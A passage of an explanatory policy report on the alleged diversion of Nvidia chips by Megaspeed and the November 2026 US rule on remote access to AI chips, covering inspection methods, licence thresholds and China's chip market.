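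The three governments hold different parts of the evidence and have not shared them well. The United States can obtain Nvidia's sales records, Singapore can examine what buyers told their suppliers, and Malaysia can inspect the machines and the customs records. Singapore says it received only "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests, and as of 13 November Malaysia had received no formal request from either country.

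### The blacklisting and its effects

The US Entity List, an export blacklist, now includes Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, SpeedMatrix, three other Megaspeed subsidiaries and Apex. Anyone who wants to supply them with goods or technology subject to US export law needs a licence, which the government will normally refuse. Officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that officials did not state in the rule that a diversion had occurred. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to contest the decision.

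Blacklisting a company blocks new supplies but doesn't remove the chips it already has. The quickest effect here came through DayOne, a Singapore company that hopes to sell shares in the United States and leased 18 megawatts of data centre capacity to SpeedMatrix. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, DayOne began telling lenders the day after the blacklisting that it was ending the contract.

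This shows that a landlord will act against a tenant when keeping it endangers the landlord's own business. Such action can come late, though, as Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Banks may be even more cautious. Before the blacklisting, Malaysian bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing for planned data centres had stalled, and one said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States began investigating it.

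### Allegations and established facts

| Claim | Evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware | Company filings and Bloomberg's import figure | Established, though the exact value is uncertain |
| Apex has a claim on SpeedMatrix equipment | Corporate records | Established |
| Apex paid in advance to rent computing power | One unnamed source | Reported |
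| Alibaba financed Megaspeed's chip purchases | Culper's analysis | Alleged |
| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | No public proof | Alleged and under investigation |

The claims about Alibaba are legally different from the claim about smuggling. Until the US rule on remote access of 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia without breaking American export law, so Alibaba could have used every chip SpeedMatrix owned legally. But Megaspeed would have needed a licence to send those chips to China.

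Ownership is a harder question. American rules also restrict sales to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. A customer that pays for the hardware in advance and can claim it after a default is much like an owner of that hardware, but that doesn't make it the cloud company's parent. Investigators would have to show that someone in China secretly owned or controlled Megaspeed, and the financing alone doesn't show this.

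### The charges over 917 servers

Newspapers often mention Megaspeed alongside a Singaporean prosecution over 917 servers, which concerns other companies. In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a director of Superphi who was also chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The charges accuse the director of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the two companies allegedly acquired the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions.

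The Aperia and Megaspeed cases seem to come from the same police work. The inquiry into server fraud that began in February 2025 covers 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The Home Affairs Ministry gives the same starting date and similar suspected offences for Megaspeed. Reuters described the earlier charges in the Aperia case as "unrelated" to Megaspeed, which is right about the defendants. None of the charges announced by mid-November named Megaspeed.

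### How a buyer can pass a seller's checks

The Aperia case is still useful because the charges describe how a buyer may deceive a seller. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), officers of the Aperia companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Police say this was false. The controller of another company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

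The second story would be especially hard for a seller to recognize as false, because every honest neocloud gives the same answer. A server maker can ask who the buyer is, where the machines will go and what they will do. But a real cloud company cannot name all its future tenants, so a vague answer is little evidence of wrongdoing. The seller also asks before delivery, when it can inspect only documents, and it loses the sale if it refuses.

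Megaspeed would have looked better on paper than many small buyers because it had a Singaporean parent, a partnership with Nvidia and a wealthy customer. But its public records did not reliably show who ran it. Alice Huang's term as managing director reportedly ended in November 2023, yet American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. When Liang's newspaper visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm there. These oddities justify more questions, but many lawful holding companies have little more than an address.

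Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Chinese tenants were therefore not a warning sign in themselves if they stayed below the cap, but Nvidia would have needed honest sales figures to check this. Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose who uses them, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

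### What inspectors can learn by counting machines

An inspector who wants to know whether chips have gone missing can compare the machines in a data centre with the seller's records. The inspector needs a list of serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, because a company that had diverted machines could simply leave them off its own inventory. At eight chips per server, 130,000 H100s would fill about 16,000 servers. Checking them all would take a long time, but a random sample can detect a large diversion. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

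1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If one in a hundred is missing, or about 160 servers, the inspector needs a sample of 300 for a 95% chance. A missing server still needs an explanation, since it may have failed or been moved to another site.

The method fails if the owner can move machines between visits. Megaspeed has subsidiaries in five countries outside Singapore, so inspectors would have to visit the sites at the same time or seal the servers they had counted. AsiaOne reported that the June 2025 check took place in Singapore, while most of Megaspeed's assets were apparently in Malaysia. The Malaysian ministry has said that its visits to data centres where SpeedMatrix is a tenant were routine and did not clear the company.

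Electricity provides a separate check. Using Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, 130,000 H100s would need about 190 megawatts. The capacity SpeedMatrix leased from DayOne could run only about 12,000, so an inspector would need to find the buildings that house the rest. Monthly meter readings would also show whether the machines had been running between visits.

Revenue is a weaker guide, but it can raise questions. If Megaspeed's $3 billion of assets were all H100s that arrived steadily through 2024, it would have had about 43,000 in use on average. At $2 an hour each, they would have earned about $750 million, but Megaspeed reported revenue of $294 million. Late deliveries, idle chips, lower prices or assets other than chips could each explain the difference, so it isn't evidence of diversion, though an inspector could still ask for the installation dates.

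Megaspeed said on 12 November that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and review its compliance with export controls, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported. The census could be strong evidence in Megaspeed's favour if the firm worked from the sellers' serial numbers and let investigators choose which machines to see, but it would persuade few people if it relied on Megaspeed's own list. The census may also become harder if the lease at DayOne ends, because SpeedMatrix would have to move any machines it keeps there.

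Even a perfect count would show only where the chips were that day, not who had been using them remotely. Someone could also move them the following week.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

The Chip Security Act, part of the defence bill before Congress in December 2026, could help BIS track exported chips between inspections by using signals from the chips.

One such method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other device has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds:

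2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26

A chip just across the border in Malaysia can reply in a few milliseconds. The owner of a smuggled chip can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. The reply time therefore gives the chip's maximum distance, not its exact position, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shenzhen.

If the owner disconnects the chip, it sends no reply. A missing reply might mean that the chip was smuggled, that it is broken or that it is on a secure network with no outside connection, so someone still has to visit. But inspectors could go first to the sites where many chips don't reply. In Megaspeed's case, regular replies from 2023 onwards could have settled most of the dispute about physical diversion. They would not have revealed Alibaba's role, because a chip in Malaysia replies from the expected location even when a Chinese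 company rents it.

### Smuggling estimates and the hyperscalers

Nobody has shown that all of Megaspeed's roughly 130,000 H100s went to China. If they had, they would make up between 8% and 44% of the 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025. These percentages are therefore an upper limit on Megaspeed's possible share.

The upper end of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the lower end because no one can count smuggled chips directly. Adding up known cases gives only a minimum. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office, involving chips worth "billions of dollars". At $35,000 each, even the bottom of Epoch AI's range would be worth about $10 billion. A full estimate must also include undetected shipments, so it depends heavily on how much researchers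 think investigators miss.

If the 917 servers in the Singaporean case each held eight chips, they contained about 7,300 chips in total. Around 40 cases of that size would be needed to reach the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Smuggling on the estimated scale therefore requires either many such cases or a few buyers as large as Megaspeed, so the outcome of the Megaspeed investigation matters for judging the estimates.

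All the buyers in these Singaporean cases are far smaller than the hyperscalers, as one would expect. A hyperscaler needs all the chips it can get for its own customers, and diverting some would risk its whole supply for a tiny gain. A new company with few assets has less to lose and can disappear.

But investigators are also more likely to notice diversion by a small company. Assets that grow ninetyfold in a year attract attention, whereas a large company could lose a few thousand chips without any visible change in its accounts. If a hyperscaler with three million chips lost 5,000, or one in 600, an inspector would need to check about 1,800 chips at random to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. Hyperscalers also retire old servers, and a dealer who buys them could send the chips to China.

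Epoch AI's figures also can't show whether hyperscalers are a source of smuggled chips, because they assume that none of those chips came through Nvidia's largest customers. The serial numbers of restricted chips found in China would be better evidence. Nvidia and the server makers could trace each chip to its first buyer, and a sample from many Chinese data centres would show how many had belonged to a hyperscaler. American investigators have no right to inspect those data centres, so they would have to rely on chips seized by customs officers, which come mostly from routes the officers already watch.

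## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can use advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them into China. Until November 2026, it could generally rent such chips from a foreign data centre without breaking US export law, although nobody could sell it the same chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has closed much of that gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule sets one licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are, and another for chips going to five countries from which BIS fears they may be diverted.

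### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not import

Export controls apply to things that cross a border, such as a chip or a copy of a program. A cloud customer who sends instructions to a distant computer gets back only the results. BIS therefore advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under the AI chip controls that BIS began to introduce in October 2022, a supplier came to need a licence to sell an H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but the subsidiary could rent an H100 from a nearby data centre.

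Chinese developers made good use of this. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as approaching the leading American systems, although Moonshot has comparatively little computing power. It also reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled hardware to develop the model. If Moonshot only rented that hardware abroad, this was probably legal at the time.

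Nvidia's own quota still allowed its cloud partners to do a lot of business with Chinese companies, up to 49% of what they offered. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s, so its owner could have rented nearly 34,000 of them to Chinese companies.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. But people had been expecting the rule for some time, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which also suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

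BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS staff will still have to interpret the text in individual cases.

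### A licence for data centres with Chinese customers

Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or moves one between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know it will serve a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule is mainly about China. BIS will review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, so the rule's strictness will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants.

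AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by Patel's research firm, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is close to its effect, but the licence requirement applies to the chip and what its owner will do with it. The rule therefore seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because a chip that an American cloud company buys and uses at home never leaves the country. Wiley reads the rule as greatly narrowing the old position on cloud computing but not completely overturning it.

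The rule is stricter than usual about chips inside foreign products. A foreign manufacturer can often avoid US export law if American components make up only a small part of a product. Morrison Foerster points out that this allowance doesn't apply here, so controlled American chips still need a licence when they are built into a foreign server.

### Twelve million TPP in chips and racks

"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. An H100 scores 15,831, so the threshold in H100s is:

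12,000,000 / 15,831 = 758

The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, which Cornelißen cites, puts it at roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. Patel and colleagues' figures for the AI Diffusion Rule imply that Nvidia's GB300 scores about 60,000. A rack holds 72 of them:

72 × 60,000 = 4,320,000

12,000,000 / 4,320,000 = 2.8

Two GB300 racks are therefore below the threshold and three are above it. A single rack of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, would need a licence only if the rule counts the chips' inference speed rather than their training speed. When Nvidia announced the system, it gave each chip a speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference. A rack of 72 chips therefore scores about 10.1 million at the training speed and 14.4 million at the inference speed.

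| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million | Servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,831 | 758 | 95 servers of 8 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 racks of 72 |
| Vera Rubin, training speed | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 racks of 72 |
| Vera Rubin, inference speed | 200,000 | 60 | 0.8 racks of 72 |

This is a very low threshold for training the most capable models. With 758 H100s, Heim and colleagues' example of a large training run would take over 19 years instead of 90 days. These chips draw about 1.1 megawatts. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year, which a university or a medium-sized company could afford. The owner of the 100-megawatt data centre could have rented about 45 times as many chips to Chinese companies under Nvidia's quota.

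The rule is less clear about whose computing power counts. In one passage the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and in another it refers to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. If BIS counts each customer separately, all ten are far below the threshold, but if it adds them together, the data centre is over it and the operator has to track the total as tenants come and go.

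### Linked data centres

The rule also adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", because a Chinese developer could easily avoid a limit that applied only to single buildings by renting 700 H100s in each of ten. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Ten sites that train one model together would very likely count as linked, because they have to exchange results constantly. It is less clear whether ten sites that each run a copy of a finished model for nearby users would count. A network that sends users to whichever site is least busy balances workloads, but separate sites with separate users may fall outside the definition. A developer could therefore keep using foreign chips more easily for inference than for training, although BIS names both training and running advanced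 models as dangers.

A cloud company with many sites has the opposite worry, that BIS may treat its whole network as one data centre. A Chinese customer with 100 H100s in each of eight countries would then exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for public comments.

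### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees, because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. For a company such as ByteDance, the exemption could cover a large amount of rented computing power.

Chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model. To rely on the exception, a cloud company has to know what its tenant is doing with the chips, but it can usually only infer this from outside. A contract that forbids other uses would give the cloud company something to show BIS, but the tenant could still break it.

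Tenants that use their chips for several purposes are even harder to assess. If a Chinese company uses 10,000 H100s to recommend products and 500 to develop a chatbot, the natural reading is that only the 500 count, which is below the threshold. Reassigning another 300 chips to the chatbot would take the tenant over the threshold, perhaps for only a weekend, with no physical change to the hardware.

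### Chips sold before the rule

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad if their use changes. Suppose a cloud company in Thailand bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them to an American start-up. In March 2027 the start-up leaves and a Chinese developer takes its place. The chips stay where they are, but the rule treats the new use as a transfer within the country, so whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator of the data centre or someone else, needs a licence. The requirement applies even to a company that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

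Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect get a shorter grace period, which ends on 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI.

The threat of future restrictions will frighten a company that wants to keep expanding, because losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips could ruin its business. The threat will matter much less to a company that already has all the chips it needs and a Chinese tenant on a five-year lease. BIS might then have to find a way to penalise that company for the chips it already has, and the company's legal case would be strongest if it had them before the rule existed.

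### Licences for five countries

Separately from the rule on Chinese customers, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. An exporter needs a licence to ship a few servers to a Malaysian bank for fraud detection, just as it does to supply a cloud company with Chinese tenants. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

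Chips going to these five countries do not need a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, whoever ships the chips has to report the transaction, and Stan describes these reports as monthly. The exclusion applies only to the licence for the five countries, so if Microsoft wanted to rent out 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company for training a language model, it would still need a licence under the rule on Chinese customers.

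BIS also made it harder for companies to get around the controls by designing their own chips. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is from a country that now faces a licence requirement.

### Why the exclusion favours hyperscalers

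Suppose Microsoft, a Japanese cloud company and a Malaysian one each order 10,000 B300s for data centres in Malaysia. Microsoft's supplier can ship the chips and file a report, but the other two companies' suppliers have to apply for licences and wait. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes an index that put the price of renting a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, renting out 10,000 of them would bring in about $52 million a month, so a three-month delay could cost each of Microsoft's two competitors over $150 million. Customers and lenders will also prefer a company that can promise a delivery date.

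The Diffusion Rule would have given Japanese and German companies nearly the same access to Malaysia as American ones, but the exclusion helps only American companies. It doesn't depend on size, so CoreWeave and Microsoft both qualify, and a ten-person start-up in Texas might too. Hyperscalers should still gain the most, because they have the money and the customers to expand quickly in several countries. They also gain from the rule on Chinese customers, since local cloud companies relied more on those customers and now have spare capacity.

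Local property owners are in a better position than local cloud companies. A Malaysian company that owns only the building and the power supply can lease them to an American hyperscaler, which brings its own chips under the exclusion.

A regulator might want this result because American authorities can demand records from an American parent company, fine it and prosecute its managers. When the buyer is Malaysian, BIS depends on a foreign government for much of this. BIS also has far fewer customer lists to examine if a few American companies own most of the advanced chips in Malaysia.

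This argument is strongest for smuggling, since a hyperscaler has little reason to divert chips it could rent out itself. But the exclusion depends on where the buyer is headquartered, which is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. Someone who wants to divert chips could set up or buy a small company in the United States. BIS tells exporters to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers, but a smuggler would try to hide it. A test based on the buyer's record and security would exclude such a company more reliably, but it would require more work from BIS.

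The exclusion also gives the five governments a grievance. Their own companies need Washington's permission to buy chips that an American competitor can install in the same country without it. Meanwhile, BIS warns of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. BIS needs those governments' help to inspect data centres and trace shipments through customs, and they may be less willing to give it.

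### Who has to know what

The rule on Chinese customers applies only to a supplier with "knowledge", and different companies know different things:

| Company | When it may need a licence | What it has to find out | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or a server maker | Before it ships the chips | Whether the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Tenants who arrive after the sale |
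| Cloud company | Before it ships chips abroad, or when the use of its chips changes | Who its tenants are, who owns them and how much they all rent | Customers behind a reseller |
| Data centre operator that doesn't own the chips | When it makes the transfer | Who is using the machines in its building | Anyone who connects through the cloud company |

As under Commerce's 2024 draft, a cloud company can't protect itself by not asking who its customers are. BIS also expects "robust due diligence" from data centres, exporters and foreign foundries. The cloud company must therefore identify its customers much as the draft proposed, but the new duty is backed by a licence requirement and mainly concerns one group of customers.

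The rule is harder to apply when chips are rented through a reseller. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company rents 1,000 GB300s to a reseller in Singapore, which passes 500 of them on to a local subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 500 chips have a combined TPP of about 30 million, well above the threshold, and the rule covers indirect access. But the cloud company deals only with the reseller. If it asked who the final users were and the reseller lied, it may not have had the knowledge that the rule requires, and Nvidia would know even less. The reseller has that knowledge but doesn't own or operate the chips, so it may not need a licence, although it might be liable for its part in a violation.

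Chinese developers might also split their rentals among companies that appear unrelated. This would be awkward for a large training run but could work well for inference, with each front company renting 700 H100s.

### First reactions

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step against loopholes that China had been using for years. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026).

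Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. If all of this is rent, it would pay for about 200,000 B300s for a year at the November price. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. Chinese tenants leaving could explain such a fall, but BIS published the rule only in the middle of that period, and a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

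Malaysia plans to warn its data centres about companies on the US blacklist, according to The Business Times. That would help with listed companies such as Megaspeed, but the remote access rule covers every company with a Chinese parent, blacklisted or not.

Unnamed sources told the paper that China's Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. If the interval depended on computing power alone, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. But the rule doesn't necessarily cut off all of Moonshot's foreign computing power, because the company can still rent below the threshold and its suppliers can apply for licences.

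Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the restrictions can't explain why the model was already late, since existing suppliers have until February to get a licence. The same source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been tightening these safeguards, so slower Chinese releases in 2027 won't by themselves show that the chip rule works.

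SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. This would take advantage of the rule's weaknesses, because inference is easier than training to divide among unlinked sites. Training in China requires chips in China, and SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only computing equipment and the chips are all H100s, there would be about 1 million of them, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling in 2024 and 2025.

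This shift is the strongest argument against the rule. Egan and Heim's case for supervised renting applies here, because no cloud company can watch or cut off a developer that uses smuggled chips in China. The rule may also make smuggling more profitable. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million even before BIS issued the rule.

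Supporters of the rule can reply that smuggled chips are expensive, come without Nvidia's support and are hard to gather into one large cluster. A Chinese developer would probably rent chips if it could, so removing that option should slow it down, even if it also makes the developer harder to monitor. BIS promises to review each case, so it could keep some of the benefits of supervised renting by granting licences with reporting conditions. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on the first decisions on applications from existing data centres.

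### Past rentals and the Remote Access Security Act

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about whether earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies were legal. A cloud company that rented to Chinese tenants before November may already owe penalties if those rentals were illegal, and a licence for future rentals wouldn't remove them. If the rentals were legal, the company only has to decide whether to apply for a licence by February.

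The 2009 and 2014 opinions are good evidence that ordinary rentals were legal. Wiley concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving Chinese customers remote access. But BIS describes its older controls as requiring a licence to export chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian company ordered 10,000 chips only because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them and paid in advance, a prosecutor might argue that the exporter had supplied them for the Chinese company. That argument is much weaker if a cloud company bought chips for the general market and later rented some to Chinese customers.

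Congress could settle the question for future rentals with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could control a foreign person's use of a restricted chip over a network, much as it controls the chip's export. BIS would no longer need to identify an export or transfer before requiring a licence. It could also regulate Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not seem to cover.

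The Act would also make the power to regulate remote access more durable, because a later administration could withdraw the November rule as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule. But the Act would not require BIS to use that power, so a future president could still allow the rentals. The AI Overwatch Act in the December defence bill would also address Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries. If it becomes law, BIS may have to revise the November rule before it finishes reading the public comments.

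## China's technology companies: concentrated buying under two governments

Chinese companies that can no longer rent as many Nvidia chips abroad also struggle to buy them at home. By late 2026, the Chinese government was as much of an obstacle as the US government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its data centre revenue, and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not let them into the mainland in bulk.

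### Who buys AI chips in China

The main private buyers are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent (which owns the messaging app WeChat) and Baidu (which runs China's best-known search engine). State-owned telecom operators and data centres built with public money also buy large numbers of chips, but there are fewer figures on their purchases.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly placed about half of Chinese customers' orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that US rules allow Nvidia to sell in China. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies ordered more than 3 million of the cards. Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million in total. Nvidia has not filled most of these orders, but they are the best recent evidence of concentrated buying.

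Their share of real demand may differ, since some buyers probably inflated their orders. Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect only 5 to 10% of what they had ordered. Even 5% may have been optimistic, because Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts expected deliveries by early 2027 at about 1%.

Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, slightly more than Meta. But these included the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. If each company's 230,000 chips were all H20s, they had the peak computing power of only about 34,000 H100s.

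### The split between Nvidia and Chinese chips

The research firm IDC counted AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's figures for the largest suppliers' shares. These figures imply a total of about 2 million chips, and the approximate numbers below are based on that total.

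| Chip designer | Share | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu's chip company) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | About 370,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Like Google, Alibaba and Baidu design some of the chips they use, so limits on Nvidia imports probably hurt them less than they hurt ByteDance.

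Nvidia's 34% share is hard to interpret because, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out, IDC did not say which products it includes. The 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or 678,000 if they were all H200s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

The figure also conflicts with a statement by Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company's share of China's data centre market had fallen to effectively nothing. IDC may have counted workstation cards installed in servers, chips that arrived through unofficial routes, or chips that got no farther than Hong Kong. If the whole Hong Kong stockpile had arrived by June and IDC included it, Nvidia's share of the chips that reached the mainland was about 6%, and Huawei's was 41%.

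Chinese designers supplied more than half of China's AI chip market by July, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). A count of chips therefore understates how much Chinese developers still want Nvidia's.

### Chips designed to fit American limits

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market, by Huang's estimate in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed test and limited total processing performance (TPP) and performance density instead, which blocked both products.

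Nvidia then designed the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, but its memory is faster, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip runs a finished model. This was the second time Nvidia had built a product just inside a published limit, and both times Chinese companies bought it in large numbers.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. It published no rule, and the public learned of the requirement from Nvidia (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock it could no longer sell. The US government reversed itself in July, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay it 15% of the revenue from these H20 sales (Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*). By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the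 quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, though slow American licensing may also have kept them low.

Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee. JD Supra describes the BIS rule that followed on 15 January 2026. This step rests on an official text, and the conditions go well beyond the promise about American supply that the GAIN AI Act's supporters had wanted. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an application gets case-by-case review only if:

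- the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers have received for use at home
- making it doesn't take foundry capacity away from equally or more advanced chips for American users
- an independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States
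- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists remote users in China and seven other places.

Because the chip must already have been on sale, Nvidia can't design a new product just under the limit, as it did with the H800 and H20. It can still make chips weak enough to avoid this licence requirement, such as the RTX Pro 5500.

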